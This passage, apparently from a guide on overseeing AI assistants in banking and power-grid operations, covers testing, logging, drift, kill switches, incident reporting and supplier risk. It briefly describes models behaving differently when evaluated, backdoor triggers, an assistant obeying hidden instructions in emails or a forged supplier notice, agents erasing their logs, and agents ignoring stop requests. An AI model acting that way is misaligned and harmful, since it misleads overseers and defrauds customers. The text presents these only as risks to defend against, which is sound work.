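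Selective review is easier to justify when errors differ in cost. Suppose each of the three errors in the risky group would cost $20,000 and the fourth $200. Reviewing everything with a 50% catch rate leaves an expected loss of $30,100 a day, while reviewing only the risky group with an 80% catch rate leaves $12,200. Spot checks on the remaining proposals would show whether the selection rules were missing expensive errors. Some of these checks should be random, because an attacker who learned the rules could keep payments just below their limits.

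### When waiting does harm

Requiring human approval before each action makes little sense for blocking fraud. An instant payment reaches the recipient within seconds, and a thief can move the money on before an investigator opens the case. The bank could hold the payment until the investigator decides, but the hold would itself be an action taken without her approval.

If *p* is the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if it goes through and *D* the cost of a delay to an honest customer, an automatic hold is worthwhile when

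*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

For a $5,000 payment with a 10% chance of fraud, the expected loss is $500. If a delay costs an honest customer $20, the expected cost of holding the payment is $18, so the bank should hold it before reviewing it. But if the payment is a deposit and a delay would cost the customer $5,000, the expected cost of the hold is $4,500. The bank should phone the customer at once instead of leaving the payment in a queue. This comparison requires a reasonable estimate of the probability of fraud, which a language model may not provide.

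Releasing a held payment is a critical use in the OCC's tiers, and the bank may not get the money back. A bank could therefore let software place holds but require a person to release them. It would then need enough investigators to review holds quickly, because false alarms delay payments for customers who have done nothing wrong.

Too much caution about automation also carries risks. The FSB lists a reduced ability to detect and manage cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI, according to PYMNTS. Grid operators have long accepted automatic action where people are too slow. When a line short-circuits, protective relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second, and engineers review the event later. But engineers can test a relay's fixed rules in advance, while a language model's response to an unfamiliar case is much harder to predict.

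## Testing, monitoring and shutdown

One test before release can't establish whether the outage-planning assistant is safe to use. The assistant may give different answers to the same question, its search index changes daily, and the supplier may replace the model. The grid operator therefore has to keep testing the assistant until it is retired.

### Tests before release

CISA and its partners recommend testing in stages. Operators should start on dedicated test equipment, where they can quickly repeat rough simulations. They should then move to realistic systems that aren't in service, including set-ups that connect the software to real hardware, before testing in live operation.

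Early tests of the outage-planning assistant could use past requests whose conflicts staff already know. The operator could then run the assistant on each day's live requests but hide its recommendations until the coordinators have decided. That way, the assistant can't influence their decisions, and the operator can compare those decisions with its recommendations to see what it missed.

Running each test once is not enough. If the assistant misses the Eastfield conflict 5% of the time, a single run has a 95% chance of passing. The operator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss:

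1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

That many repeats would be expensive for every question, so the operator could keep them for cases where a wrong answer might damage equipment.

A test result applies only to the combination of model version, standing instructions, documents and tools that the operator tested. If the supplier changes the model, the earlier result no longer applies. Before switching, the operator should run the new version on the same cases and review every case where the old and new outputs differ.

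*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to explain why testing before release is not enough. Most tests take place in controlled settings that don't reflect how people use a system. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. The report sorts monitoring after release into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. It found few validated methods, and it lists detecting drift and logging across distributed systems among the remaining problems.

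### NIST's 2026 draft on evaluation

In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for designing tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation builds its own assessment from "events" and "tools", which produce data on the qualities it wants to measure. The method has four stages, and a grid operator might use them like this:

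1. **Articulate and organise.** The operator decides that it wants to catch more outage conflicts without delaying maintenance.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses a test on past requests and a trial with coordinators, and defines what counts as a missed conflict.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs both.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It asks what the results support and what they leave open. For example, good results from spring may not cover ice storms.

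The draft contains no list of tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, welcomes this because organisations can become good at completing assessments without assessing the right risk. He highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it. For instance, if a supplier tunes the assistant on the operator's test requests, the score will rise even if live performance doesn't, so the operator should keep some tests secret from the supplier.

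The flexibility is a drawback for small organisations, which may want to be told what is enough. NIST (2026) is also preparing separate guidance for automated benchmarks, and asked the public when such tests are less useful than other kinds. Comments on the August draft closed on 6 October.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the bank runs 3,000 test cases through the payment-investigation assistant and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

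(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives the rule of three:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

With 3,000 tests, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%. If the assistant handles 1,000 cases a day, that is one failure a day. The bank would need 30,000 clean tests to bring the limit down to 0.01%. A few failures raise the limit:

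| Failures in 3,000 tests | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |

The calculation depends on the tests being independent and representative of real cases. If the bank takes 300 cases and rewords each one ten times, rewordings of the same case will tend to fail together, so the results may provide little more evidence than 300 tests would. The limit would then be closer to 1%.

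The bank also has to recognise failures. According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework mentions using a language model as a judge, which makes it affordable to grade thousands of answers. But if the judge misses a fifth of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean results is about 0.125%. People should grade a sample of the answers to estimate the share of failures the judge misses.

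### Why attackers are different

A random sample of past cases helps predict how the assistant will handle honest customers, who don't choose their payment references to make it fail. It is less useful against an attacker, who looks for the rare input that works and then uses it every time. A backdoor's trigger phrase is the extreme case, and 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it.

Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose the assistant follows a hidden instruction in one of every 1,000 malicious emails. Someone who sends 3,000 such emails has about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent:

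1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

CISA and its partners recommend regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. This is the right kind of test, but the rule of three doesn't apply to it, because even if five testers fail to break the assistant in two weeks, a more skilled attacker with more time might succeed. Red teaming is better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none remain, so the limits on payments and permissions have to hold even if an attack succeeds.

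### What to log

If the $84,000 payment to the false Harrow Valves account goes out, the bank will need to reconstruct how that happened.

| What to log | What the bank can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Identities of the user and the assistant | Whether the investigator or an automatic job started the request |
| Full prompt, including standing instructions | What she asked and which rules were in force |
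| Retrieved passages and their document hashes | Whether the forged notice was in the prompt |
| Model version and settings | Whether the supplier had just changed the model |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the assistant looked in the supplier register |
| The answer | What it recommended, word for word |
| Approvals and overrides | Who released the payment, and when |

The bank has to store the answer because running the same prompt again may produce a different one. It shouldn't rely on asking the assistant why it recommended the release, since the explanation would be newly generated and might not match what happened.

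CISA and its partners advise operators to log the AI system under a different identity from those of ordinary users and machines, so that the assistant's actions aren't mistaken for the investigator's. They also recommend logging network traffic and tracking outgoing data by device and identity. These records may show a leak that the application's own log missed.

Crowell & Moring suggest that banks consider whether they can compare the log with what the system was permitted to do. Software could do this every few minutes for the payment-investigation assistant, which has a short list of permitted actions. Releasing a payment isn't on the list, so an attempt to do so should trigger an alert, even if the payment system blocked it.

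### Keeping logs out of an agent's reach

An agent that can edit its log can remove evidence of its mistakes, either by following a hidden instruction or because someone told it to tidy up files. The application should therefore write the log itself, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. It should immediately copy each entry to a separate system with different administrators. The linked hashes that protect provenance records can also protect the log.

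The logging system can fail too. For important actions, such as holding a payment, the bank could require the application to record the request before acting. This would stop the assistant whenever the log goes down, so the bank would have to fall back on its older fraud rules.

Logs contain copies of customer records, and logged prompts may contain secrets that the user was allowed to see but the log's readers are not. The bank needs to restrict who can search the logs. It should also treat logged text as untrusted, because if a second language model monitors the logs, an instruction that a fraudster typed into a payment reference could reach that model too.

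### Record-keeping rules for securities firms

US brokers already have to keep many of these records. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep communications relating to their business for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place, and some other records for at least six years. Brokers can store electronic records in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they have also been able to use a system with an audit trail, which records every change or deletion, who made it and when, so that the original can be recreated.

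The rule doesn't mention prompts or language models. An AI assistant's message to a customer about her shares is clearly a business communication, but it is less clear whether a broker must keep a draft that an employee read and discarded. Keeping both is legally safer, though it increases the amount of sensitive text that a thief could steal.

A firm can clean up after an attack and still meet its duty to keep records. If a broker's AI assistant retrieves a forged email, staff should remove the email from the search index but may have to keep the original in an archive that the assistant can't read.

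### Measuring drift

After release, the cases themselves drift. A new scam appears or a plant alters its process, and earlier tests become a poorer guide.

The population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used for credit scoring, measures how far a mix of categories has moved:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *q* is each category's share in the original data, *p* is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that when the bank tested the payment-investigation assistant, half the questions concerned missing payments and half concerned suspected fraud. Six months later, 70% concern missing payments and 30% concern suspected fraud.

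| Query type | Share at test, *q* | Share now, *p* | (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing payment | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.067 |
| Suspected fraud | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.102 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.169 |

The index is about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. But with ten categories and only 100 questions in each sample, the index averages roughly 0.18 even if nothing has changed, so a small bank could get frequent false alarms.

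The bank also has to compare current data with the original baseline. If the share of missing-payment questions rises from 50% to 70% in five equal monthly steps, the index comparing each month with the previous one stays below 0.01, so an operator who looked only at the latest month's index would miss the change.

Free text causes a more basic problem, because the index measures only the categories that someone chose. Fraudsters could switch from forged letters to forged video calls while the split between categories stayed at 50/50, and the index would be zero. A new type of question may be counted under "other". If the bank creates a category for it, that category's original share is zero and the formula has no finite answer, so software usually substitutes a small number for the zero. The index for queries also can't detect a supplier's update that makes the answers worse.

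A bank therefore needs other measurements. It could track how closely retrieved passages match the questions, how often investigators reject recommendations, and how well the assistant answers a fixed set of questions with known answers. Later outcomes, such as whether a released payment turned out to be fraudulent, matter most, but they may take weeks to become known.

For equipment, CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, which flags values outside their normal range, such as an unusually long predicted downtime. They also recommend updating models continually with new plant data. This can correct drift, but each update must be tested and could introduce poisoned data.

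### Who may stop the system

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops an agent automatically, for example after 20 holds in an hour. A kill switch lets a person stop the agent. Both need to work outside the model, because an agent following an attacker's instructions may ignore a request to stop.

For the payment-investigation assistant, a stop could work as follows:

1. Someone on duty triggers it, without asking a manager.
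2. The identity service cancels the assistant's tokens and refuses new ones. The payment system has to check for cancelled tokens, or a ten-minute token would keep working until it expired.
3. The application cancels queued actions and background jobs. Closing the chat window wouldn't do this.
4. Existing holds go to investigators.
5. Staff copy the logs, memory and settings before they change anything.

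The bank may need to withdraw only one of the assistant's permissions. If the assistant is holding the wrong payments but finding records correctly, staff can remove its ability to hold payments and leave the search running. Restarting the assistant should be harder than stopping it. For example, one person could have the authority to stop it, while restarting it could require two people and a new set of tests.

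Corporate Compliance Insights argues that this authority must exist before an incident, because a model can repeat the same fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products, asked 230 US banking professionals where their bank was least prepared. About 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators.

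*72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, in American Banker, adds these figures together in its headline and overstates them. A bank may have some capability even in its weakest area, and some of the 230 respondents may work for the same bank. The survey is still a reason to hold a drill, which would show within an hour whether the kill switch works and whether the night shift knows who is allowed to use it.

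An older trading failure shows why the drill matters. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff removed new code from seven servers where it was working, and the problem got worse. No language model was involved, but a bank could make the same mistake by returning to an earlier version of an agent without testing it first.

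### Finding the customers affected

Stopping the assistant doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the forged Harrow notice was in the index for nine days, and the assistant worked on 1,800 cases in that time. Staff first withdraw every copy of the notice and correct any stored answers and case notes that repeat the false account number.

Next, they search the log for the notice's hash and find that the notice was in the prompt in 14 cases. At five minutes each, they can review those in 70 minutes. Without a record of retrieved passages, they would have to review all 1,800 cases, which would take 150 hours.

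Staff could also rerun the 14 cases without the notice to see which recommendations change. Because the assistant's answers vary from run to run, they should run each case several times with the notice and several times without it. If the assistant recommended release in nine of ten runs with the notice and in one of ten without it, the notice very probably caused the difference.

The bank then has to contact customers whose payments went to the thief and try to recall the money. It should also check on customers whose genuine payments to Harrow were held, since they may have paid late fees. Steptoe advises banks to consider whether they can identify affected customers and reconstruct what went wrong. The bank should test this before an incident by choosing an old document at random and timing how long it takes to list the cases that used it.

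### Reporting incidents

Both sectors have reporting rules, though regulators wrote them for cyberattacks and computer failures.

| Rule | First deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| US bank incident rule | 36 hours after the bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts the bank's business, or is reasonably likely to |
| NERC's incident standard | One hour after the operator determines that an incident is reportable | An incident that compromises or disrupts protected grid computer systems |
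| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Four hours after the firm classifies an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | A major incident in a financial firm's computer systems |

A wrong answer from a model may not trigger any of these reporting rules. If a chatbot misquoted a fee to 4,000 customers for a month, the US rule would probably not require a report, because every computer would have worked normally. Consumer law would still apply. Similarly, the outage-planning assistant could give bad advice for weeks without anyone compromising a protected system.

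CISA and its partners want operators to add AI failures and attacks on AI systems to their existing incident plans. A useful plan would name who decides whether an event is reportable, since several reporting deadlines start with that decision.

### DORA and dependence on a few suppliers

DORA has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers outside technology services, which would normally include a language model that a bank uses over the internet. Firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and assess whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. For services that support important functions, firms must also have a contractual right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a tested plan for leaving it.

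Suppliers must also warn firms of developments that could seriously affect their ability to provide the agreed service. A new model version might meet every promise about speed and availability yet give worse advice on fraud, so a bank should ask for notice of version changes separately. National Law Review reports that the OCC, a US bank regulator, thinks ordinary service agreements may not adequately cover AI risks, and encourages banks to consider whether suppliers must give advance notice of material changes.

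A bank may depend on a model supplier without knowing it. It might buy fraud software from one company and a customer chatbot from another, both built on the same model. If each product were down 1% of the time, both would be down together 0.01% of the time if the failures were independent, but 1% of the time if they all came from the shared model. If one product accepted a forged letter as real, the other might too. National Law Review points out that the OCC's framework extends to a bank's suppliers' suppliers, and that outsourcing doesn't generally relieve the bank of responsibility.

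DORA lets EU authorities supervise suppliers that matter to the whole financial system. Their first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host language models, but no company whose main business is developing them. Supervisors can therefore examine much of the computing infrastructure that runs these models, but they have a less direct view of how specialist developers train and change them.

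Using two suppliers reduces the risk of losing service, but instructions that work well on one model may work badly on another, so the bank has to test both regularly. If it doesn't have the resources for this, a plain search tool and its older fraud rules may be a more dependable backup than a second model that nobody has tested for a year.

A bank faces the same problem on a planned date when a supplier retires a model. The bank has to test the replacement before the supplier withdraws the old model. It should then cancel the old system's accounts and tokens, delete its memory and stored copies of customer data, and keep the logs for as long as the law requires. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. Without one, a nightly report might keep using the retired assistant's last output long after it had gone out of date.

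### Failures on the public record

Most public accounts of AI failures in banking concern customer service. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer phones. The bank reversed the cuts in August and admitted the jobs had not been redundant. The payments company Klarna also resumed hiring human agents that year, after its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service.

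Both cases were mainly failures of evaluation, because the companies judged their systems by cost or the number of calls and learned about the quality of service too late. Neither case involved stolen money or a known attack.

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of a language model causing a power cut, a water-safety incident or a large unauthorised payment by a bank's own agent. The banks that tightened controls on their own agents in November were reacting to incidents elsewhere. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that these events are rare, because few utilities or banks let language models act alone, and those that do have little reason to publish their mistakes. Banks' dealings with examiners are also largely confidential.

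Broad counts of incidents and lawsuits don't show how often these systems fail. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* reports that the annual number of AI incidents in financial services rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. American Banker cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though that figure isn't limited to finance. Use of the technology also grew enormously in those years, and a multiple alone doesn't show whether incidents rose from one to eight or from 100 to 800. Estimating a failure rate requires both the number of cases handled and the number that went wrong, and companies rarely publish either.
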